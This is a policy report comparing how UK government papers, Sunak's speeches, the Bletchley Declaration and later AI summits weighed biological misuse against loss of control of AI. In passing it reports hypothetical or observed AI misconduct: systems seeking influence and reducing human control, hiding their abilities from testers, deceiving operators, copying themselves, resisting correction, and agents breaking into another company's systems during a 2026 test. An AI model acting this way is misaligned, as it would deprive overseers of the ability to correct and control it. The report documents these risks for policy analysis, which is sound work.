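Public documents don't show whether anyone reported a biological model under the order. The government promised in the Federal Register notice to keep companies' answers confidential, so a company could have reported a model without the public knowing. ESM3 is the most likely candidate, because its developers announced it while the order was in force and put its compute at ten times the threshold. Biohub mentions the developers' promise to keep people in government informed about their work, but not a report under the order.

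### What researchers have proposed instead

While the order was still in force, *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommended an alternative in which regulation would begin with a narrow group of advanced biological models. A model would qualify if it was trained with very large compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data, or with less compute on especially sensitive biological data that is not widely available.

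The first test would have covered no models at the time, since even ESM3 used only about a hundredth of that compute. The second could apply to a small model trained on dangerous data. That approach fits Epoch AI's later finding that data limits progress more than compute does. However, someone has to decide which data is sensitive, and a list of such data could help an attacker.

Another approach is to sort models by what they do. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, a federal notice, listed types such as protein design tools, viral vector design tools and automated laboratories, and the list included no computing threshold. Epoch AI's 2026 survey used nine functional categories, adapted from an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. A category can cover small models, but it also includes much harmless research, so regulators would still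 need a way to find the few dangerous models within it.

That would require better tests. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers have built several tests for general-purpose AI but still lack basic measurements of what biological models can do and how quickly this is changing. The 2026 survey supports this, since only 2.3% of the models had a documented evaluation of risky capabilities before release, and most of those were large language models.

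## How did the UK government's papers rank biological misuse and loss of control?

The UK government's ranking of misuse and loss of control varied. In September 2023, officials planning the Bletchley summit gave the two dangers equal standing. In October the government published three papers on the risks of AI, each of which weighed them differently. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then began his own list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons and ended it with loss of control.

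### The prime minister's meeting in May and the Taskforce

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. According to the official statement, reproduced in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". That phrase doesn't mention biological weapons, although national security could include them. Two months earlier, the government's white paper had mentioned existential risk only as an example of a risk a central team might monitor.

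In April, the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, initially meant to help Britain build and adopt large AI models and to make them safe. By the time ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, it mainly studied the risks of the most capable models.

In early June, Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the Taskforce, told TalkTV that the near-term risks of AI were "actually pretty scary". People could already use it to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or launch large cyberattacks, he said, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He treated existential risk as a separate matter. Amodei divided the dangers in much the same way before the US Senate seven weeks later, but he placed the biological danger two to three years ahead. Clifford's claim about what people could already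 do was also stronger than anything in the government's own papers that autumn.

### Two dangers of equal standing

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, emphasised loss of control when he spoke to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023) reported that he expected the summit to protect "humanity's future" by countering the risk of "losing control of the machines".

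Three days later the government published an introduction to the summit, which it updated on 31 October. In the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit*, officials named two categories of risk on which the meeting would focus:

1. Misuse, for example when someone uses new AI capabilities to carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. Officials warned that this could cause significant harm, including loss of life.
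2. Loss of control, meaning risks that could come from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions".

Officials promised to focus on both misuse and loss of control and did not rank one above the other. Biological attack was only an example of misuse, while loss of control was a category of its own, so on paper loss of control had higher status than biological attack. But officials explained misuse much better, giving examples and a consequence for it and neither for loss of control. A minister from another country could have learned from the introduction why governments should worry about a biological attack, but not what a system out of control might do.

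The introduction left most other harms, including misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs, to existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to each country's own policies. Officials thought these could best deal with them, and said they wanted to avoid duplicating work and to keep the meeting to about 100 participants. In Britain, the relevant policies were those announced in the March white paper, so the harms that had dominated it were outside the summit's main focus six months later.

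Critics of this choice complained, Computer Weekly reported, that the government was concentrating on catastrophic but speculative risks instead of harms that AI was already causing. By late October the government had broadened the plan slightly. In *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a press release about the three papers, it kept the two main categories but promised that the summit would also discuss election disruption, bias, crime and online safety.

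Officials extended the introduction's scope beyond frontier AI to some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, which matters for biology. They also noted that general systems might use specialised ones as tools. For example, a chatbot could operate a protein design program.

### How the discussion paper divided its space

*Frontier AI*, the main October paper, groups individual risks under the headings of societal harms, misuse and loss of control, in that order. The order is weak evidence of priority, because the UK government stated that the paper did not represent its policy, and officials wrote that their choice of examples was not meant to play down other harms. They placed only one danger above the rest, a loss of trust in AI, which they called "the overarching risk" because it could permanently deny people the benefits of the technology.

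The section on loss of control is about three times as long as the section on "Dual Use Science risks", which covers biological and chemical weapons (1,207 words against 392, excluding headings and footnotes).

The misuse chapter as a whole is somewhat longer than the discussion of loss of control. It runs to roughly 1,500 words, including about 740 on cyberattacks and about 350 on deliberate disinformation. Biology got less space than loss of control partly because it shared its chapter with these subjects. Loss of control was also less familiar and more disputed, so officials needed more space to explain how it could happen at all. Still, its word count shows that they did not treat it as an afterthought.

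### What the discussion paper concluded about biology

The UK government described several ways AI might help someone make a weapon. A chatbot can tailor scientific instructions to its user and has some ability to find out why an experiment is failing. It can also direct laboratory equipment itself when connected to robots or a cloud laboratory, and it can make specialised design tools easier to use. Some of those tools can already propose new proteins or help engineers combine desired properties in a biological agent. Their developers often release them openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply.

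Officials then qualified almost all of this, judging that current systems still had a limited effect on biological and chemical security and that significant barriers remained for new laboratory work. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about how large the risk was, and that nobody yet knew whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this".

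That admission matters most because the case for special concern about chatbots depends on uplift, the extra help they give an attacker. Officials could plausibly explain how AI could provide that help, but they had no measurement of how much it provided.

The UK government's papers predicted that the danger of biological misuse would grow. Near-future models might know more, plan better and produce images or video that make laboratory instructions easier to follow, and better automation might remove some of the remaining barriers.

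### What it concluded about loss of control

The UK government described two routes to loss of control. People could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, or the systems themselves could act to gain influence. Officials thought the second would probably be easier if people had already handed over significant control.

As evidence for the first route, officials pointed to recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients. Organisations keep using such systems because they are cheap or still do at least as well as people. Officials expected competition to strengthen this incentive as AI improved. They compared the problem to climate change, where many people may recognise what is happening and still find it difficult to stop.

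These examples show that organisations rely on flawed systems, but not that people have lost the power to switch them off. A hospital can still withdraw a bad algorithm. The serious version of the first route depends on much deeper reliance than anyone had seen in 2023.

For the second route, officials described early signs of three abilities that a system might use against human control:

- Manipulation. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side. In a later survey they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often.
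- Cyberattack. A system that could break into computers might gain money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure.
- Replication. No system could yet survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet without help, but research had found that AI agents could do some of the necessary tasks.

Officials judged that none of these abilities was yet strong enough to pose a significant risk, and noted that some people doubted they ever would be. As evidence that a system would be disposed to use such abilities, they cited many laboratory examples of AI systems pursuing goals their developers had not intended.

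They called one version of the danger "hypothetical and hotly disputed". The phrase follows a statement that loss of control could be catastrophic only if AI systems gained some control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones. It therefore most naturally refers to catastrophic loss of control, not to every case in which people rely too heavily on a machine.

In both assessments, despite their different lengths, officials thought that current systems posed little danger, that later ones might pose much more, and that experts disagreed. The main difference was timing. Officials linked the biological danger to "near-future" advances, while the experts who considered an AI takeover of influence likely did not agree on when it might happen. The paper's remedy for both was more research.

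### The intelligence assessment put digital crime first

The second paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, covered a much shorter period, only the next 18 months or so, and left out military uses. Officials drew on intelligence assessments as well as published research and expert advice.

*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* judged that digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, were the most likely and would have the greatest impact by 2025. Political risks, such as manipulation of the public, would become as significant. Physical risks would probably rise as companies built AI into more infrastructure.

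The annex lists six of the most significant risks:

- cyberattacks
- new weaknesses in computer systems that use AI
- loss of trust in information
- political and social influence
- insecure use and misuse of AI within organisations
- weapon instruction.

The last item, weapon instruction, is the only one that covers biology. Officials wrote that violent groups could use AI to gather knowledge about physical attacks, including those with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The officials did not describe the list as a ranking, but its order fits their main judgement that digital risks came first.

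Officials also wrote that knowledge might not be enough, because an attacker would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. The annex states that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to impede sophisticated physical attacks. On the annex's scale, this means a probability of 95% to 100%. Officials added that the barriers had been falling and that AI could speed this up.

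Loss of control is not on the list. The nearest entries concern organisations that use AI carelessly and come to depend on opaque suppliers. Officials warned of unexpected risks from unpredictable AI systems but did not discuss systems that resist human control.

The annex's forecast is compatible with Amodei's warning because the two cover different periods. Amodei had warned in July 2023 of a danger two to three years away, or between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The annex's forecast covered about 18 months, ending in spring 2025. The annex also gave a "realistic possibility", defined as 40% to 50%, that generative AI would speed up related fields such as biotechnology by 2025, and expected any resulting increase in risk mostly after that date. On its evidence, biological attack was not the most urgent threat to Britain in those 18 months, but the annex did not claim that the threat would continue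 to rank low.

### The science office looked ahead to 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote the third paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September. The paper also carries a note that it is not government policy. It gives more attention to loss of control than to biology.

They imagined five versions of the year 2030:

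| Scenario | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Terrorist groups try to develop bioweapons with openly released AI agents | Agents take over data and computing power to complete their tasks |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Not mentioned | Most operators think their systems are technically safe |
| AI "Wild West" | Not mentioned; misuse is mainly fraud, espionage and political interference | Not mentioned |
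| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Not mentioned, though officials fear what "bad actors" might do with the system | Testers can't tell whether a system hides its abilities, and it may be able to improve its own code |
| AI disappoints | Not mentioned | Slow progress gives safety researchers time to catch up |

Only one scenario mentions bioweapons, in a clause about what intelligence services are starting to notice. The fourth scenario is largely about control of AI. The officials left out largely favourable futures and new government policies because they wanted readers to test possible responses, so the scenarios can't show which danger was more likely.

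Elsewhere in the paper, the officials listed eight categories of future risk. The first was new capabilities for malicious actors, which would include biological misuse. Two others matched the discussion paper's two routes to loss of control: an autonomous model that takes harmful actions after humans lose oversight of it, and a dependence on AI that people can't undo.

They also gave existential risk its own section. They found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, but noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. They described three ways it might happen. A system with harmful goals might avoid correction, one company's models might come to control many key systems and then fail, or people might become irreversibly dependent on systems they did not understand. None of these requires a biological weapon or a person who wants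 to cause a catastrophe. The summary mentions misuse as a possible cause of an existential threat, but the matching sentence in the main text does not.

The officials cautioned that many people who expected artificial general intelligence soon had a commercial interest in it, and that AI companies needed to keep investors' attention. The experts they interviewed estimated that it would arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never.

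Their practical advice resembled Amodei's idea of treating nearer risks as practice. They wrote that work on today's harms would probably be good preparation for some later ones, and that it would be inefficient to divert attention from clear, near-term risks to unpredictable future ones. But the nearer risks they meant were already visible harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation, while Amodei meant a biological attack in a few years.

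They suggested more specific measures against loss of control than the discussion paper had. These included tripwires that would shut down a misbehaving system, compulsory reports on the training of large models, and required assessments of whether developers could contain a system or switch it off. They presented these as possibilities and cautioned that experts disagreed about whether reliable shutdown was technically feasible.

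The Government Office for Science promised a fuller account of its scenarios "shortly", but the government did not publish the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* until April 2025. In a later update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, officials wrote that departments across government had used the scenarios widely.

### How Sunak ordered the dangers

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told his audience that the new papers, including an assessment by the intelligence community, provided a "stark warning". He then named the dangers in this order:

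1. AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons.
2. Terrorist groups could use it to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale.
3. Criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse.
4. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely.

This almost reverses the order of the intelligence-based annex, which put cyberattacks and other digital crime first and weapon instruction last. Sunak may have ordered the dangers partly by severity rather than likelihood, but severity alone can't explain why loss of control, potentially the worst, came last. Starting with weapons also let him present a danger listeners already understood before a less familiar one.

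He qualified only the last danger, telling people not to lose sleep over it, saying he did not want to be alarmist, and acknowledging that some experts thought it would never happen. He gave no such caveat about weapons, although the discussion paper described the effect of current systems as limited and noted that nobody had measured it against web search. A listener could reasonably have concluded that only the evidence on loss of control was unsettled, when the papers treated the evidence on biological weapons as uncertain too.

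Sunak nevertheless discussed loss of control at greater length than the other three risks. Straight after naming it, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's May statement on extinction. The statement named no cause, but by quoting it there, Sunak presented it as a warning about systems that escape control. He argued that leaders had to take such warnings seriously, however unlikely the danger, when they came from so many of the technology's biggest developers.

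He still did not propose a legal duty. He would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. But he thought companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own models, especially as only governments could properly assess risks to national security. His plan was an AI Safety Institute inside government that would examine new models for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme.

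### Which danger the press led with

News organisations emphasised different dangers when they reported Sunak's speech. The summary of the BBC's *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* mentions no danger except chemical and biological weapons. The full story, which FBC News (2023) reprinted in Fiji under the same title, opens with weapons and mentions loss of control in the second sentence. For Reuters, Sandle (2023) kept Sunak's order in *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks*, listing weapons, then the spreading of fear, then escape from human control. The Daily Express took its headline from the first of these dangers in Spyro's (2023) *Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons*.

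Other news reports led with extinction or loss of control. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* mentioned bioweapons only below the headline, and LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) began similarly. Scotland's Herald put humanity losing control in its headline. City AM's *No10*, which covered the government's papers, led with the fact that they did not rule out an existential threat.

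Few news reports followed the intelligence assessment. eNCA's *'New dangers and fears': Sunak outlines AI risks ahead of summit* was an exception, covering the assessment's findings on digital crime as well as those on terrorists' weapons. Officials were most confident that digital crime would matter by 2025, but it was perhaps too ordinary to compete for coverage with bioweapons and human extinction.

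These reports are few, but they differ from the coverage of the US Senate hearing in July. Reuters and the Washington Times both led with biological weapons then, after Amodei gave a speech almost entirely about them. Sunak gave reporters two alarming subjects, and editors chose which one to lead with.

### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, carry out safety research and share what it learned with governments, companies and the public.

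Early tests would probably cover four areas:

1. Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, disinformation and acquiring weapons.
2. Societal impacts, such as biased answers, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
3. System safety and security, including whether determined users could break a model's safeguards.
4. Loss of control, including whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

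Biology came in the first area and loss of control in the last, but ministers did not call this a ranking. More importantly, loss of control had its own area. The earlier White House commitments covered testing whether models could copy themselves, but not whether they misled their testers or resisted correction. The British plan named both deception and resistance to intervention. It also covered "tendencies", so testers could examine what a system was inclined to do as well as what it could do.

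The Institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It could not stop a company from releasing a model that had done alarmingly well on a biological test or had deceived its testers. Sunak said companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models, but they had done so voluntarily.

Ministers argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because the tests required very sensitive knowledge. This argument is strong for tests involving weapons, since a company may not know which details of a pathogen are dangerous and officials may not want to tell it. It is weaker for loss of control, because a company or university can test whether a model copies itself or deceives its operator without state secrets.

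In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. These examples were all forms of misuse, but the Institute also continued to work on loss of control. The change mainly reduced the second area of its work, societal impacts, part of which was dropped.

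The Institute's research agenda, published later that year, divides the two dangers between programmes. One studies chemical and biological misuse, and another tests companies' safeguards against all kinds of misuse. Work on loss of control is spread more widely. Some researchers measure what autonomous systems can do, including whether they can copy themselves. Others look for ways to limit the damage from a system that nobody can trust, or to train systems that pursue the goals their developers intended.

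## What did governments agree at Bletchley Park?

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They agreed that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm if people misused them or failed to control them. The declaration did not rank these two dangers, and it imposed no binding duties.

### The paragraph on frontier risks

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is mostly about the benefits of AI, the harms it can do in daily life and the value of cooperation. One paragraph, the fourth, is about the risks of frontier AI.

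The governments began that paragraph with a definition close to Britain's own. They added "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, so a powerful protein design tool might qualify as well as a chatbot. They then wrote that substantial risks may come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The sentence lists misuse first but does not rank the two dangers.

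In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments said they were "especially concerned" about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and about frontier AI amplifying risks such as disinformation. They also warned of the potential for serious or even catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional".

The words "such risks" refer to both misuse and control. Read literally, the concern about biotechnology covers both a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot and an AI system that does something dangerous with laboratory equipment against its operators' wishes. Officials had mostly discussed the first case, and many readers probably thought only of it.

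The Declaration never mentions weapons of any kind, nor chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. It refers to "biotechnology", the name of an industry, so a reader who had not followed the debate might not realise that officials were worried about deliberate outbreaks. Two days earlier, the G7 countries, all of which endorsed the Declaration, had welcomed a code of conduct that listed all four CBRN risks, so the omission can't have come from a general reluctance to discuss the subject.

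The wording on control is just as cautious. "Issues of control" could mean anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to a system nobody can switch off. The reference to alignment suggests a system with the wrong goals more than the gradual handover of decisions to AI that British officials had described a week earlier.

### Who endorsed it, and what they promised

The 28 countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

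The governments agreed on a two-part agenda. They would identify risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them, and each country would develop its own policies, which might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

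The governments said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control", but did not require it. Governments could also honour the text without passing a law.

The next day, ten of the countries and the European Union met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss testing new models before release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and the governments agreed to develop their own ability to test, "depending on their circumstances". China was not part of this agreement, although its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui,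 attended closed meetings of government leaders that day. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported that nobody publicly acknowledged his presence at the time. Wu had called for countries to work together against the unintended harms of frontier AI, which is closer to the language of control than of misuse.

### How the wording took shape

Sunak's advisers travelled to China, the United States and the European Union to settle the text, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. Matt Clifford, who had warned in June about recipes for bioweapons, was by then the prime minister's representative for the summit.

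Clifford later said in a ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*, that during the talks he found Beijing more willing to discuss AI safety than he had expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, his hosts presented on CBRN risks and AI systems that copy themselves, much as a Western safety researcher might. So a lack of Chinese interest, at least among researchers, does not explain why the Declaration omits weapons.

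Clifford also said that the British team had expected from the start that the global part of the agreement would be "thin", with much closer cooperation among Western countries alongside it. He thought China agreed partly because it felt behind in AI at the time, and he wasn't sure the same text would have been possible six months later. He had helped organise the summit and had an interest in its reputation, but he was fairly frank about how little the Declaration contained.

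A draft dated 16 October, which British officials had sent to the countries attending, gives more direct evidence. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted it.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant" of the frontier risks | "Substantial risks" |
| What could go wrong with control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
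| Source of the worst harm | "The most dangerous capabilities" | "The most significant capabilities" |
| Scale of possible harm | "Significant, even catastrophic" | "Serious, even catastrophic" |

Negotiators softened several phrases, most of all in the passage on control. The draft described AI systems that might act to gain influence over people, which is one of the two routes to loss of control in the British discussion paper. The final text omits this description. However, both versions include the words "potential intentional misuse", and the draft already raised particular concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

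Neither Clifford nor the Bloomberg reporters identified who asked for these changes. The European Commission is an unlikely source, since it wanted the text to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks. A government might have objected because it doubted that machines could seek influence, or because it found the phrase alarming.

Biology was easier to agree on than cybersecurity. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the countries present had already joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. This was true of China and the United States, but Israel had not joined. Frank thought cybersecurity was harder because many people in Washington regarded China as a threat. Discussion at the summit therefore stayed on attackers who did not work for any state.

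### What the roundtables concluded about each danger

The first day began with four roundtables on risk. The UK Government's programme listed misuse first, with biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples, followed by unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. The introduction to the summit had implied that misuse and loss of control would each have a session.

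British officials published a short summary of each session in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), after discussing the main points with the chairs. The summaries are not British policy, and they don't record who held which view or how many people agreed.

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister | Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister |
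| Models of 2023 | Make attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers | "Relatively easily controlled"; no existential risk |
| Future models | Risks will grow as models become more capable and easier to get | May plan better and act more in the world; unclear whether they could ever substantially evade control |
| Suggested response | Testing, research and government action to complement company safeguards | Testing and research, limits on what people hand over to AI, and possibly a pause in some development |

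The attacks in the first summary include "designing biological or chemical weapons", so participants were blunter in this session than their governments were in the Declaration. They were also more confident than British officials had been a week earlier about whether frontier AI added anything to web search, though the summary cites no study from that week that settled the question. It also puts cyberattacks and weapon design in the same sentence, so it is unclear whether participants thought AI already helped with both. "Slightly easier" is therefore best read as the judgement of well-informed participants rather than a measurement of uplift.

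In the session on loss of control, participants said that the models of the day were easy to control because they needed a person to prompt them, usually failed at plans with many steps, and could do little in the physical world. All three limits were likely to change. Participants thought there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from later systems, a phrase the Government Office for Science had used in its October paper. They included misuse among the possible causes, along with misalignment and poor control.

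According to the summary, participants thought it "may be suitable" to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier AI development in the near term, so that people could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while safety research caught up. They added that this would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting around it. The Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in its open letter in March, and now a document published by the British government raised the idea too, though with heavy qualification.

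The danger participants considered more distant prompted talk of a pause, rather than the tests and safeguards discussed for the one they thought had already begun. This is possibly because companies already had some safeguards against misuse but little to stop a capable system from evading control, so slowing down was more attractive. The summary doesn't give this explanation, however, and a single participant may have suggested the pause.

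Frank's account for CSIS quoted the reassuring statements about current systems and left out the pause. He also wrote that delegates had resolved to define which decisions people should never hand to AI. The summary records only that such decisions exist and that society should work out how to avoid relying too much on AI.

In the session on leaps in capability, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, participants worried that nobody can withdraw an openly released model after discovering that it helps with misuse. Scientists at another session wanted "non-removable off switches". Participants in the roundtable on society used the word "existential" for the threat that AI already posed to democracy and human rights.

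### The chair's statement

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants in the two-day summit found potential harms from misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". They disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to deal with current harms and frontier risks at the same time.

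The statement also records eight subjects for future summits, including several policies more ambitious than anything in the Declaration. Some participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that governments should begin testing models during training. Another proposal was an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. Election interference is the only form of misuse with its own item, and none of the eight mentions biology. A rule that developers must prove their models safe could cover biological misuse, but the omission suggests that weapons did not dominate the discussion of what to do next.

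The most concrete result was a planned report on the state of the science, which Yoshua Bengio would lead. Every country present welcomed the report. Bengio had told the US Senate in July that loss of control concerned him more than disinformation.

In the speech that closed the summit, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak listed the dangers in increasing order of severity, from social harms such as bias, through misuse by "bad actors", to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely". He did not mention biological weapons, though he had started with chemical and biological weapons in his speech a week earlier, on 26 October. Both speeches put loss of control last, but he called it unlikely only in the first.

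### Kamala Harris's speech in London

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about AI safety at the US embassy on 1 November, the first day of the summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she named two catastrophic dangers: cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often called these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger humanity's existence.

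That was an unusual use of the term. In that year's debate, people who spoke of existential threats from AI often meant systems that escape human control, which Harris did not mention. The omission appears deliberate. A White House background note, which the reporter Bilbassy-Charters (2023) included in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, gives the same two examples of existential threats, but the executive order that President Biden had signed two days earlier lists evasion of human control as a danger, so the administration had considered it.

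Harris then argued that other threats also deserved action because they were already causing harm and could feel existential to the people affected. Her examples were an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also suggested that a flood of disinformation could be existential for democracy. She said the definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

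Harris called bioweapons a profound threat that demanded global action. But she spent much longer on present harms, and she argued that the word "safety" applied to them as much as to catastrophic ones. According to the background note, officials thought many people in the debate wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and Harris wanted to use her visit to argue against that.

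The next day, in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023), she said that part of the American role had been to require some appreciation of the full range of risks. Her speech probably came too late to affect the Declaration, because British officials had aimed to finish the wording by 25 October. American negotiators may have pressed the same point earlier.

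### Objections to the summit's scope

Campaigners had already made a blunter version of Harris's complaint. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations from several continents, sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quoted the letter's main points. The signatories called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that AI was already harming people, for example when an algorithm fired them or a lender judged them by their postcode.

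The letter contains two separate objections, one to the summit's priorities and one to who was invited. A government could accept that biological misuse deserved urgent attention and still agree that it had invited too many companies and too few unions. In the passages Cantwell-Corn quoted, the signatories also did not distinguish biological misuse, which some officials thought might be only a few years away, from the more disputed danger of losing control of AI.

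Other critics disliked the term "frontier AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traced it to a paper that OpenAI published in July and noted that four leading companies had then adopted it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. His point also applies to biological misuse, because a policy for the next generation of models would miss any model already on sale that could help an attacker.

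The organisers had answered much of this in advance. In September they had left the other harms to existing international bodies and national policies, and they had arranged four workshops with British institutions to hear from more people. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, was not persuaded, and observed that the March white paper "makes no regulatory changes". Sunak's own reason for focusing on existential risks was that their consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

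Sunak had a good case for holding one meeting on dangers that no other international body was handling. His argument was a weaker answer to British workers, who had no new legal protection, and it did nothing for groups that wanted to take part. Frank wrote that most of the civil society organisations in London that week met at the British Library instead.

The governments addressed present harms in the Declaration before turning to frontier risks, writing that fairness, privacy, bias and human rights were "critically important". In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies extreme risks from AI, welcomed the attention to present harms and warned that work on frontier systems must not detract from it. He also thought key aspects of alignment were still poorly defined, which made it hard to know what a promise to address "issues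 of control" would require.

### The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments addressed both dangers more specifically at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from models that help non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. China did not sign that statement. Sixteen companies separately promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risks below them. In Paris in February 2025, the French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and about 60 countries and organisations endorsed a statement on matters such as access to AI, jobs and energy use. The statement mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control.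 The United States and Britain declined to sign it, and the British government complained that it did not do enough on national security. India organised the February 2026 summit in New Delhi around seven themes, most of them about economic development and wider access to AI. One theme was "Safe and trusted AI", but none was specifically about biological misuse or loss of control.

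## Was biological misuse better evidenced than loss of control?

In November 2023 the evidence for biological misuse was slightly better than the evidence for loss of control. Biologists had questioned chatbots about weapons and received some expert answers, but nobody had published a study measuring whether those answers would help an attacker more than a web search would. The main test of whether a leading model could escape its developer's control had found that it couldn't, and most other evidence about loss of control came from games and harmless experiments.

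The evidence on both biological misuse and loss of control has grown since 2023. Chatbots have become much better at helping people plan a biological attack, but a large trial in 2025 found no clear benefit from using them in the laboratory. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

### The biological and chemical evidence by November 2023

The oldest experiment that officials and experts cited was about chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes work at a small American company that used an AI model to propose new medicines. The model normally penalised toxic molecules, but for a Swiss conference on weapons threats, the researchers made it reward toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents and new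 molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic.

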